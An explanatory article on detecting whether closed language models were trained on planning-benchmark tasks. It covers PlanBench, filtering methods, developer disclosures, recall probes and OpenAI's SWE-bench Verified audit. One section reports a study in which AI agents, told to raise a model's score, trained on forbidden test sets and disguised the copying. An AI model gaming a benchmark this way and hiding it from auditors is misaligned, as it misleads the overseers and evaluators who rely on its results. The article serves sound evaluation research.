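# Judging whether closed language models were trained on tasks like those in public planning benchmarks

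## Planning benchmarks, closed models and what contamination means

A planning benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether a computer system can find a sequence of actions leading from a given starting situation to a given goal. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, wrote such tasks to compare specialised planning programs, and since 2022 have also given them to large language models. Many of the tasks are on the web, along with the programs that generate new ones.

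Most of the strongest language models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the company's interface and the company publishes neither the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) nor its training data. When a closed model does well on a planning benchmark, an outsider cannot tell from the score how much reflects an ability to plan and how much reflects practice on similar tasks during training. *Exposure* means that a given task, or one closely resembling it, appeared in the model's training. *Contamination* means that the training included benchmark tasks, or tasks similar enough to raise the benchmark score. The terms are kept separate because a model can be exposed to a task without gaining from it.

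### A planning task with three blocks

Blocksworld is the most familiar setting for planning tasks. In one example task, a red block sits on a blue one, an orange block stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have the blue block on the orange one. A single hand holds one block at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal can be reached in four steps: unstack red from blue, put red down on the table, pick up blue, and stack blue on orange. A plan that starts by picking up the blue block fails at once because the red block is on top of it.

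The fixed rules of this small world are its *domain*: the kinds of object, the relations between them (on, clear, on the table) and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Putting a block down, for example, requires that the hand is holding it; afterwards the block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty. An *instance* is one task within the domain, with its own objects, starting state and goal. Planning researchers write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, normally with one file for the domain and another for the instance. The core of the instance file for the three blocks looks like this:

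```
(:objects red blue orange)
(:init (on red blue) (on-table blue) (on-table orange)
       (clear red) (clear orange) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on blue orange))
```

Because a planning problem defines its starting state, actions and goal explicitly, a program can grade the answer. The usual one, VAL, steps through the plan from the starting state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. It needs no reference plan and accepts any valid plan.

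Most instances come from a *generator*, a program that takes settings such as the number of blocks and returns a new task. PDDL cannot specify which instances are legal, so the Blocksworld domain file doesn't rule out a block that sits on itself. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have therefore written generators by hand, leaving the constraints implicit in the code, and that they can sometimes describe a set of instances only as whatever a certain generator can produce. A test set made this way is a sample, and anyone who runs the same generator with the same settings draws from the same distribution.

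Many of the domains come from the International Planning Competition (IPC), which has compared planning programs at intervals since 1998. According to *IPC* (2019), a paper presenting a machine-learning data set built from planning tasks, each competition introduced domains that the entrants had not seen. Contributors often supplied a generator with their domain, and a public repository holds a number of these generators.

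### PlanBench and the agentic benchmarks

PlanBench extended this tradition to language models. Researchers, most of them at Arizona State University, put a first version online in 2022 and a much larger one in 2023. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) starts from two competition domains: Blocksworld, with 600 instances in the main set, and Logistics, with 285. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities.

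A template turns each PDDL task into plain English. The standard prompt gives the rules of the domain, one worked instance with its plan, and a new instance without a plan. Software then extracts the plan from the model's reply, converts it back into PDDL and passes it to the checker. Of the eight types of test, one requires a valid plan and another requires an optimal plan. The other six are simpler tasks related to planning, such as predicting the state after a series of actions, judging whether a proposed plan works, or repairing a plan after an unexpected change.

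The benchmark also contains disguised tasks, meant to test whether a model's performance rests on the stated rules or on what it has learned to associate with words like "block" and "truck". These tasks replace every meaningful name with an arbitrary one and keep the structure the same. One version uses misleading words, and the other uses random strings of letters and digits. In the "Mystery Blocksworld" prompts in the appendix of *PlanBench* (2022), to unstack a block is to "feast", to put it down is to "succumb", to pick it up is to "attack" and to stack it is to "overcome". The four-step plan above would read feast, succumb, attack, overcome. A conventional planner handles the original and disguised versions identically, while language models have tended to score lower on the disguised one. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the technique, which is older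 than language models, to Drew McDermott's Mystery domain, a disguised transport problem.

PlanBench contains about 26,250 prompts, counting the obfuscated copies. All of it is public, including the code that generates new obfuscations. Later retests by the same group repeatedly used one static set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) used a new obfuscation made from random strings because they were concerned about possible contamination from the published one.

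Each PlanBench task fits in a single prompt and reply. In agentic benchmarks, the model works over many steps, using tools or acting in a simulated environment, and planning is only part of what these benchmarks measure.

- *TravelPlanner* (2024) consists of 1,225 travel requests, for which the model has to gather information with tools and draw up an itinerary that satisfies several constraints together.
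- Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put the model in the place of a customer-service agent who talks to a simulated customer, works on a database and must keep to company rules; the grade depends mainly on the state of the database at the end.
- *SWE-bench* (2023) takes 2,294 real software problems from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a repair counts, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, if it can be applied to the code and the associated tests then pass.

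### What an outsider can see of a closed model

Companies train a language model in stages, and a benchmark task can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns from examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Planning tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well because one program can generate as many as needed and another can check the answers with very little computation.

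Outsiders can mostly only guess whether a given company has used them that way. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the PlanBench team could only speculate that it had gone through a reinforcement-learning phase on synthetic data. Evidence from models that are open to inspection gives the worry some basis. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3. They found reworded versions of programming-benchmark tasks in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. The reinforcement-learning data contained verbatim copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team had filtered its data against benchmarks but missed these copies, an error it has since corrected.

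An outsider can run no such search on a closed model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the outsider gets | Typical closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to prompts of the outsider's choosing | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word | Sometimes, in part |
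| White-box | Weights, internal activations, the ability to fine-tune freely | No |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Documentation at most |

Some companies also show the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which can offer clues about its training. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planning tasks with every name scrambled. In its reasoning text, the model often identified the domain anyway, for instance naming the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from the grid structure alone. This shows that the model was familiar with Sokoban, as expected for a famous puzzle, but not whether any particular test task was in its training data. Even this limited evidence was unavailable for o1, because OpenAI kept its reasoning text hidden.

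The last row would settle the matter. Published weights would not replace it, because even auditors with white-box access typically do not get the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Companies' own statements do not fill the gap either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlap with the evaluations of its models.

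### Four degrees of resemblance

"The model has seen this before" can mean several things. In the simplest case, *the same instance*, the training data contain the three-block task above, word for word or with trivial formatting changes, perhaps along with its plan.

A *semantic duplicate* of a test item has different wording but the same logical core. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item. They call contamination by semantic duplicates *soft*. The three-block task with crates and a crane in place of blocks and a hand would be a semantic duplicate, as would its "feast" and "succumb" version, but a search for matching strings would find neither.

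A task from *the same domain or generator* is a more distant match, with different blocks, a different starting state and a different goal, but the same rules. Such tasks are easy to mass-produce. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes making 28,000 unique Blocksworld instances for its experiments. A task that shares only *the same task format* is the loosest match. A model may have been trained to read PDDL files and write plans in the expected layout, but only in domains unrelated to blocks. It would then make fewer clerical errors on a Blocksworld test.

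The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp, and in small domains they almost disappear. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways. That gives about 250,000 pairs of a start and a different, fully specified goal, but only about 2,100 if block names are ignored. Anyone who generated 28,000 random instances of that size would almost certainly produce semantic duplicates of many PlanBench tasks without having looked at PlanBench. Corrêa and colleagues generated new instances with the competition's own settings, some with up to 477 blocks, and at that size a chance duplicate is practically impossible. Their tasks still come from well-known domains, however, so a model could not have trained on the same instances but may have trained on others from the same domains.

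What counts as a duplicate is also unclear for more general problems. Spiesberger and colleagues include training items that pose a more general problem solvable by the same method. A well-known general method for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. This always yields a valid plan, though often not the shortest. A textbook page that teaches the method could therefore count as a semantic duplicate of every Blocksworld instance where any valid plan will do, but it would be less help on PlanBench's optimal-planning test.

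### Where practice ends and contamination begins

Nobody defends training on the test items themselves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses the common label for it, the "cardinal sin" of machine-learning evaluation, and notes that it can happen through paraphrases and derived datasets, among other routes. People disagree about training on material that resembles the test items less closely, especially other problems from the same domain.

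On the strict view, a test of planning should use tasks that are new to the system. The organisers of the numeric tracks at the 2026 International Planning Competition withheld both domains and problems from the entrants until the evaluation, so that nobody could tune a planner to them. For a similar reason, PlanBench's prompts spell out the rules of the domain, so that a model has to work from them rather than repeat what it met in training. If a model has already worked through thousands of Blocksworld tasks, its score shows little about its ability to plan from a description.

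On the permissive view, any system acquires a skill through practice, and a new instance of a familiar domain is a fair test of that skill. The planning community applied this principle in the learning tracks of the 2023 IPC, where systems learned about a domain and then faced unseen instances of it. Developers who check their training data often apply about the same standard. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks, including some from a successor to τ-bench, and looks for direct reuse and close paraphrase. A different customer-service task, with other requests and rules, would presumably pass this check. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a stronger form of the argument, that developers may reasonably try to include all common tasks in training, since a model that handles them is useful however it learned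 to do so. They accept this aim as legitimate, but they want the departure from the usual separation of training and test data stated openly, and they doubt that interpolating between familiar tasks is as good as handling unfamiliar ones.

Much of the disagreement over contamination can be resolved by stating what the score is meant to support. A haulage firm that wants trucks scheduled need not care whether the model practised on Logistics, but this matters to a researcher who cites the same score as evidence that the model can plan in unfamiliar domains. It is still difficult to tell a learned skill from a learned template. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much agents learn from training tasks, faces this problem too. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, improvement may only reflect reuse of a template, and if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement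 shows nothing about the ability to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies beforehand what knowledge should carry over and what changes in the test. An evaluator of a closed model has no such control over what the model was trained on.

That evaluator has to find out whether exposure happened, and in which degree. Then comes the question of whether it raised the score, which does not follow automatically. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on semantic duplicates, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on one reasoning benchmark and hardly moved on ZebraLogic. And if the purpose is to compare models, the evaluator also needs to know whether the effect was the same for each. Write a model's score as *s* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is what it would have scored without the exposure and *e* is what the exposure added. The gap between models A and B is then

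*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> = (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose model A scores 80 on a benchmark and model B scores 70. If training on similar tasks added ten points to each score, both scores are too high but A's lead is real. If it added ten points to A's score alone, the two models would have tied without it. The published scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one occurred.

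## Listing how a task could have reached the training data

An evaluator can settle part of the exposure question before prompting the model by compiling an exposure list. The list records when the benchmark, its solutions and its generator became public, where copies exist, and what each developer says about the dates and filtering of its training data. Compiling it first stops the scores from influencing which routes into the training data the evaluator takes seriously. It also keeps any unpublished tasks off the developer's servers until the evaluator has decided how to use them.

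For a closed model, some entries will remain unresolved, and marking them "unknown" at least shows readers that someone checked. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) propose a disclosure form to accompany benchmark scores, and the form accepts "unknown" as an answer. They expect this will often be the truthful answer for closed models, because probing from outside cannot verify that a benchmark is absent from the training data.

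### Publication dates and training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data. If a benchmark came out two years before the cutoff, the training data could include its files, although the developer's web crawl may have missed them or a filter may have removed them. If the benchmark came out after the cutoff, the training data cannot include its files, provided that the date is right and applies to all the data.

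The relevant date is when the tasks first appeared, which may be well before the benchmark was released. PlanBench appeared in 2022, but both of its domains had featured in the planning competition by 2000, and people have been posting instances, plans and course exercises for them ever since. In most fields, the list needs a separate entry for solutions. This matters less in planning, because anyone who has a small Blocksworld task can solve it in moments with a conventional planner.

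A task written after the cutoff can still closely resemble older ones. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds according to the precaution that fails to prevent each one. New items prevent a model from remembering an answer, but they don't prevent what the paper calls distributional contamination, where a new item follows an old template. For example, a Blocksworld instance generated today is newer than every model's cutoff but follows the same template as older instances.

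Training data can also include material from after a model's stated cutoff. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 stated that the vast majority of the pretraining data ended in September 2021, but a footnote added that the pretraining and post-training data contained a small amount of more recent material. PlanBench came out after September 2021, but the more recent material could have included it, because a few hundred short planning tasks amount to very little text.

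Developers now do a lot of training after the first pretraining run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the sequence for two models with published weights. The larger, Super, started from an earlier model's weights and trained on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to imitate the predictions of a bigger model. It then trained on 100 billion tokens of a mixture that included Indian-language text, 35 billion to extend the length of text it can handle, and 65.4 billion of software-engineering material, such as code repositories, bug reports with their fixes, and records of agents at work. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed, and another company's model, Kimi K3, generated some of the fine-tuning examples.

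Each of these stages has its own data with its own dates, so a single cutoff date can't describe them all. A model trained on another model's outputs may also pick up some of what that model learned from a benchmark, whatever the dates of its other training text.

Tasks could also have reached the training data through earlier testing. Running a benchmark through a company's interface sends the company the prompts, and its terms of service at the time determine whether it may train on them. The exposure list should therefore record earlier evaluations of the same tasks, including the evaluator's own.

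### New tasks from an old generator

A benchmark's task generator can supply training data without anyone copying a test item. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach small language models to notice a mistake and return to an earlier step. For one experiment, they used the published PlanBench framework to generate Blocksworld instances with 3 to 12 blocks. A conventional planner, Fast-Forward, solved them, and the team converted the plans into text. They set aside 30% of the resulting 9,132 tasks for testing. For training, they used the 3,035 remaining tasks that needed at most 16 actions.

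Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the test tasks before training, 29% after training on correct plans alone, and 50% after training that also included failed attempts. The starting score of zero is probably partly due to the unusual answer format, which required the model to mark every step with tags. Still, a model trained this way has practised on PlanBench's kind of task, produced by PlanBench's own tools, but a search of its training data for PlanBench's test items might find only chance matches among the smallest instances.

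Beresnev and colleagues described what they did, but a company that runs a generator inside its reinforcement-learning process does not have to publish the tasks or even store them. The exposure list should therefore include the generator, with its date, the settings used for the benchmark (for Blocksworld, mainly the number of blocks) and any known training sets made with it.

### How developers filter benchmarks out

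Developers try to remove benchmark tasks from their training data, and most of their filters look for text that also appears in the benchmark. An n-gram filter looks for shared runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translates training text into 36 languages, this method became standard practice with the GPT-3 family of models.

*Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens in it also occur in a benchmark task. None of the project's own training tasks overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal work. Only one of the other datasets it examined did, in 0.5% of its tasks. Substring filters compare characters instead of tokens, and the method published for GPT-4 looks for shared stretches of 50 characters.

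A canary string is a long random identifier that benchmark creators put in each file so that developers can find and drop any document containing it. This works if developers search for the string and every copy of the tasks has kept it. Newly generated instances never had the string, and papers that print sample tasks in an appendix usually leave it out, as do datasets that convert the tasks to another format.

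Text matching works badly on planning tasks because it can flag different tasks as matches and miss other versions of the same task. In an English version of the three-block task, the starting state might include the words "red block is clear, the orange block is clear, the hand is empty". This run of exactly 13 words would also occur in many different tasks where the red and orange blocks are clear, and a 13-word filter would flag them all. The filter would miss the PDDL and obfuscated versions of the task, because they share no such run with the English one.

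Translated tasks can also get past the filter. *MultiSynt/MT* cites earlier work in which translated benchmark items escaped text matching and still inflated scores, so the project filtered its English documents before translating them. It also trained models with and without the flagged documents and found no consistent difference between them. A match in the training data is therefore a reason to look further, but it may not have affected the score.

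### What a search of open training data found

To see how much gets past such filters, researchers have to search by meaning in training data that are open to inspection. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They found the closest matches to benchmark tasks with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A language model then judged whether the matches for two programming benchmarks were semantic duplicates, and the team inspected the matches for the other two benchmarks by hand.

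| Benchmark | Type of task | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of 100% of problems |
| CodeForces | Competition programming | Semantic duplicates of 76% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries built from logic trees | No duplicates |

The first two figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function that computes this in another programming language. A large collection of code would very likely contain such a function. Among the CodeForces pairs, 63% had the same underlying algorithm but a different problem statement, while 15% were close to word-for-word. Counting only recognisable restatements of a problem would give lower contamination figures.

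The search could also have undercounted or overcounted duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their percentages as lower bounds, since they left 99% of the pretraining data unsearched and their judge missed some real duplicates. But each problem had up to 500 candidate matches, and one false match would be enough to count the problem as duplicated. A second, stronger judge rechecked the flagged pairs to limit false matches.

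The team then ran published filters on the pairs they had confirmed. GPT-4's 50-character method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, the highest share for any single filter, and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. The method published for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.04% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.87% and 0.57%. These shares are low partly because the Olmo team had already put its data through a 13-gram filter, which presumably removed the easiest matches. The test therefore measures how much a further filter of the same type would remove.

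ZebraLogic is the closest of the four benchmarks to a planning benchmark, since programs can generate its puzzles and check the answers. About 70% of its puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger had a verbatim copy in the training data. The copies could be found because the data were public, and the same mistake in a closed model's data could go unnoticed outside the company. The search found no copies from MuSR. None of the four benchmarks tests planning as such, so an evaluator can't apply these rates to PlanBench.

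### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues also surveyed what nine model releases say about filtering, four of them for closed models. Claude Opus 4.5's documentation describes exact matching, substring matching and 20-grams. GPT-3's describes 13-grams, and GPT-4's describes substring matching. For Gemini 2.5, Google reports n-grams and a check on meaning but does not name the method. The survey found that newer releases either don't mention filtering or refer to older documents. Even when the method is fully described, an evaluator also needs to know which benchmarks the developer filtered against.

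A broader audit by Angulo and colleagues covered 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and the rest evaluation papers. None addressed all five kinds of contamination in the audit's scheme. The fifth kind is answers that a model finds during the test. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed (median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the finer distinctions in the results may be unreliable.

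The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary covers the main categories of data, the names of large public datasets, the web domains the provider scraped most heavily, and the use of synthetic data, but not overlap with benchmarks. If a code-hosting site is among the listed domains, the crawl could have included the PlanBench files, but the summary will not show whether it did.

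NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3.5 shows what a fuller disclosure looks like. The company compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks in four steps:

1. It reduced each training sample to its problem statement and stripped out template text that recurs throughout a dataset.
2. It shortlisted benchmark questions that shared n-grams with the sample or were close to it in meaning.
3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified each shortlisted pair and rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
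4. The company removed every sample with a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or more.

This removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, of which 5,878 were reinforcement-learning tasks. The removed samples matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. Some of those appeared in Chinese translation. Task descriptions from Terminal-Bench appeared almost word for word in reinforcement-learning prompts, with different file paths. Eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones for agents or experts, had no matches.

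NVIDIA also tested the procedure by disguising questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, from random typing errors to translation, and mixing them with unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge detected 87.5% of the disguised questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false alarm in 12,763. Text matching alone detected about a quarter. These rates are for the judge working on its own. In the real run it received only pairs shortlisted by two checks that use less compute, so a sample that neither check flagged stayed in the data.

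The list of benchmarks, which may be the most useful part for someone evaluating planning, includes τ-bench and three versions of SWE-bench but not PlanBench or TravelPlanner. The analysis also leaves out the pretraining data. One of its contaminating labels, "method leakage", covers training problems that the same method solves and that differ from the test question only in surface details or numbers. If NVIDIA extended the analysis to planning, that label, read literally, could include nearly every Blocksworld task a generator can produce. A developer would then have to decide whether to throw them all out.

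### When AI agents assemble the training data

When developers filter training data, they assume that whoever assembles it is trying to keep the tests out. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when AI agents assemble the data. They gave each agent a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, and told it to raise the model's score. The rules forbade training on the test data, and a language model audited the agents' code.

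In an extended round of runs, the audit raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The most common violation was loading the test set and training on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA, repeated ten times. Other agents copied test questions into scripts as "synthetic" examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed the function names, which disguised the copying.

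Two of the routes could also mislead a careful human. The public files of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, include a subset labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. Opus 4.6 used a popular programming dataset that contains problems derived from another benchmark, HumanEval. An evaluator can look for both problems in advance by checking the subset labels in each public copy and which larger collections contain material from the benchmark.

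The experiment gives little evidence about how often this happens inside companies. An agent with ten hours to improve one benchmark is under far more pressure to cheat than a team building a general-purpose model, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their automated auditor can produce both false positives and false negatives. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, so even when a developer sincerely states that it does not train on test sets, the statement's reliability depends on how well the developer checks the data its agents collect.

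### An exposure list for PlanBench

The list below is for PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks and a closed model released in 2026.

| Question | Entry | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| When did the tasks become public? | The domain by 2000; PlanBench in 2022, enlarged in 2023 | The model could have met the test items |
| Are solutions public? | Worked examples are in the prompts; any planner can produce the rest | Treat all solutions as public |
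| Is the generator public? | Yes, with code for new obfuscations | New instances and new disguises may be in the training data |
| What related training sets exist? | The 3,035 tasks of Beresnev and colleagues; the 28,000 instances of *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* | Practice material exists outside the benchmark |
| Where are there other copies? | Search code and dataset sites; note dates and subset labels | Each copy may lack the original's warnings |
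| What is the model's stated cutoff? | Take it from the documentation; almost certainly later than 2023 | Dates do not exclude verbatim exposure |
| What did later training stages contain? | Unknown | Reinforcement learning on Blocksworld remains possible |
| Did the developer filter against PlanBench? | Unknown, unless the documentation names it | Text matching would miss PDDL and obfuscated versions anyway |
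| Who has already run these tasks on the company's models? | The PlanBench team, repeatedly, and others | Check the terms on training with customers' prompts |

Based on these entries, the model was almost certainly trained on Blocksworld in some form, and very probably on semantic duplicates of the smaller test items. It is unclear whether it was trained on the 600 test instances themselves, and generating new instances with more blocks would remove only that doubt. If the evaluator instead wrote a new domain and kept it offline, the entries on publication, copies and earlier use would all be "none". The later training stages would still be unknown, and the model might have been trained on similar domains or on PDDL in general.

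## Asking the model to recall the benchmark

The exposure list for PlanBench could not show whether a closed model was trained on the 600 published Blocksworld instances. An evaluator can look for evidence of such training with a *recall probe*, a prompt that checks whether the model can reproduce benchmark content that the evaluator hasn't shown it.

A model that correctly fills in missing text either saw the text in training or inferred the missing part from the rest of the prompt. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) therefore hide only words that are hard to infer, which makes recall the more likely explanation.

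A model may fail to recall a benchmark because it was never trained on the text, because it was trained on the text but didn't retain it, or because the company stopped it from reciting the text. Ravichander and colleagues tested models on the news articles that GPT-4 had recited almost word for word, according to evidence in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. By May 2024 the models no longer reproduced the articles exactly, probably because of further training or an output filter.

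### Cutting, hiding and naming

The simplest probe is to give the model the start of an item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using ten items from each of 14 dataset splits (a split is the training or test part of a dataset). In the guided prompt, they named the dataset and split and asked for the exact ending. In the general prompt, they left out the names and asked only for a suitable ending. If the model's ending is closer to the original with the guided prompt, the names presumably helped it retrieve the text.

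One item came from WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles. Its first part describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." GPT-4 wrote the published second part, "The cat waited at the top", when given the guided prompt, but wrote a longer sentence when given the general prompt. However, the second part of a WNLI item typically repeats some of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that had learned this format could have produced the ending without having been trained on the item.

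Golchin and Surdeanu tried two rules for calling a whole split contaminated. One required the guided completions to overlap with the originals significantly more than the general ones did. The other required GPT-4, acting as judge, to find one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten completions. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of two human experts in 27 of 28 cases. The experts judged the completions without seeing the training data, so this agreement shows that GPT-4 can replace a human reader but doesn't show that the verdicts about training were right. Two further checks used data the models were known to have seen. After fine-tuning on parts of three datasets, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least one item from each exactly. GPT-4 also gave near-exact copies of training problems from GSM8K, a mathematics set that OpenAI had disclosed using.

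*Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), a later probe by the same authors, has the model recognise an item instead of reciting it. GPT-4 writes versions of the item with only individual words changed, and the model under test has to pick out the original. A filter that blocks recitation should interfere less with this test.

Other probes hide part of the middle of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed a wrong answer from multiple-choice questions, because the question doesn't determine which wrong answers its writer chose. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, ChatGPT supplied the exact missing option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. Planning tasks have no wrong options to hide, so an evaluator would have to hide a word or a name, which models can often guess without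 having seen the task.

Ravichander and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 could fill in hidden words in text it hadn't been trained on, using GPQA, a set of science questions released after the model's training cutoff. When ChatGPT chose informative words to hide, GPT-3.5 filled in 38.84% of them. When the researchers hid only words that one small model assigned low probability and another failed to predict, the figure fell to 6.59%. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPQA, it filled in more than 80% of the words hidden by either method.

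The 38.84% is evidence against assuming a chance rate close to zero, as some studies do. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports that six models restored a hidden word in 47.4% of MMLU questions on average, and compares this with 0.002%, the chance of drawing the word at random from a vocabulary. A model that had never seen the questions would easily beat that baseline.

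Newer items make a better baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a probe by Ranaldi and colleagues that used column names in database files, a kind of text somewhat like PDDL. GPT-3.5 restored 33.42% of the names in an older dataset and 13.21% in a newer one. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that three models correctly guessed hidden options much less often in newly generated questions than in established benchmarks. The comparison is only fair if the old and new items are equally easy to guess, and the column names in the older dataset may simply be more ordinary.

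An evaluator can also give the model only a task's identifier and ask for the task. The prompt then contains very little from which the model could infer the answer.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used several of these approaches on closed models from three companies. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had selected with human reviewers in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes how the company came to suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in some cases because the tests were faulty. In one task from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text mentioned the parameter and correctly dated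 it to around Django 4.1.

For the wider audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the reference fix and the tests.
2. It had up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and could adapt to earlier answers.
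3. After each turn a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of reference fixes or task text. OpenAI printed one transcript for each, and the three differ considerably in strength.

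Gemini's response is the most convincing. The prompt gave the ID of a Django task but no description. Gemini returned a nearly exact title, the file path, the changed search pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The ID contains the project's name and the number of the code change on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned all this from Django's public history without being trained on the benchmark, but in either case its training data included the solution.

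Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The reference fix consists of deleting those lines, so they were in the library before the fix, and a model trained only on the older code could have reproduced them. The question already included the fact that the fix stopped a certain automatic conversion.

GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of its description, which said that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and method and wrote the two added lines exactly, including a condition on the password that the hint didn't mention, but it put them in a different place. The reference fix first looks for the username under an alternative field, such as an email address, and then checks whether it is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks before looking there, so it would reject a login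 that supplied the username under the alternative field. Only the added lines match, although OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix. A strong programmer might have written something close to those lines from the hint.

OpenAI concluded that all the models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The transcripts support the claim of exposure, most clearly for Gemini, but they can't show how widespread it was. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong contamination for each model, or a false-alarm rate from tasks too new for the models to have seen. The questioner had the answer and 15 turns on each of 500 tasks, so a few apparent hits could come from good guesses and unnoticed hints. The closest thing to a control is OpenAI's remark that the same procedure found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro,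 a newer benchmark that OpenAI has since audited too.

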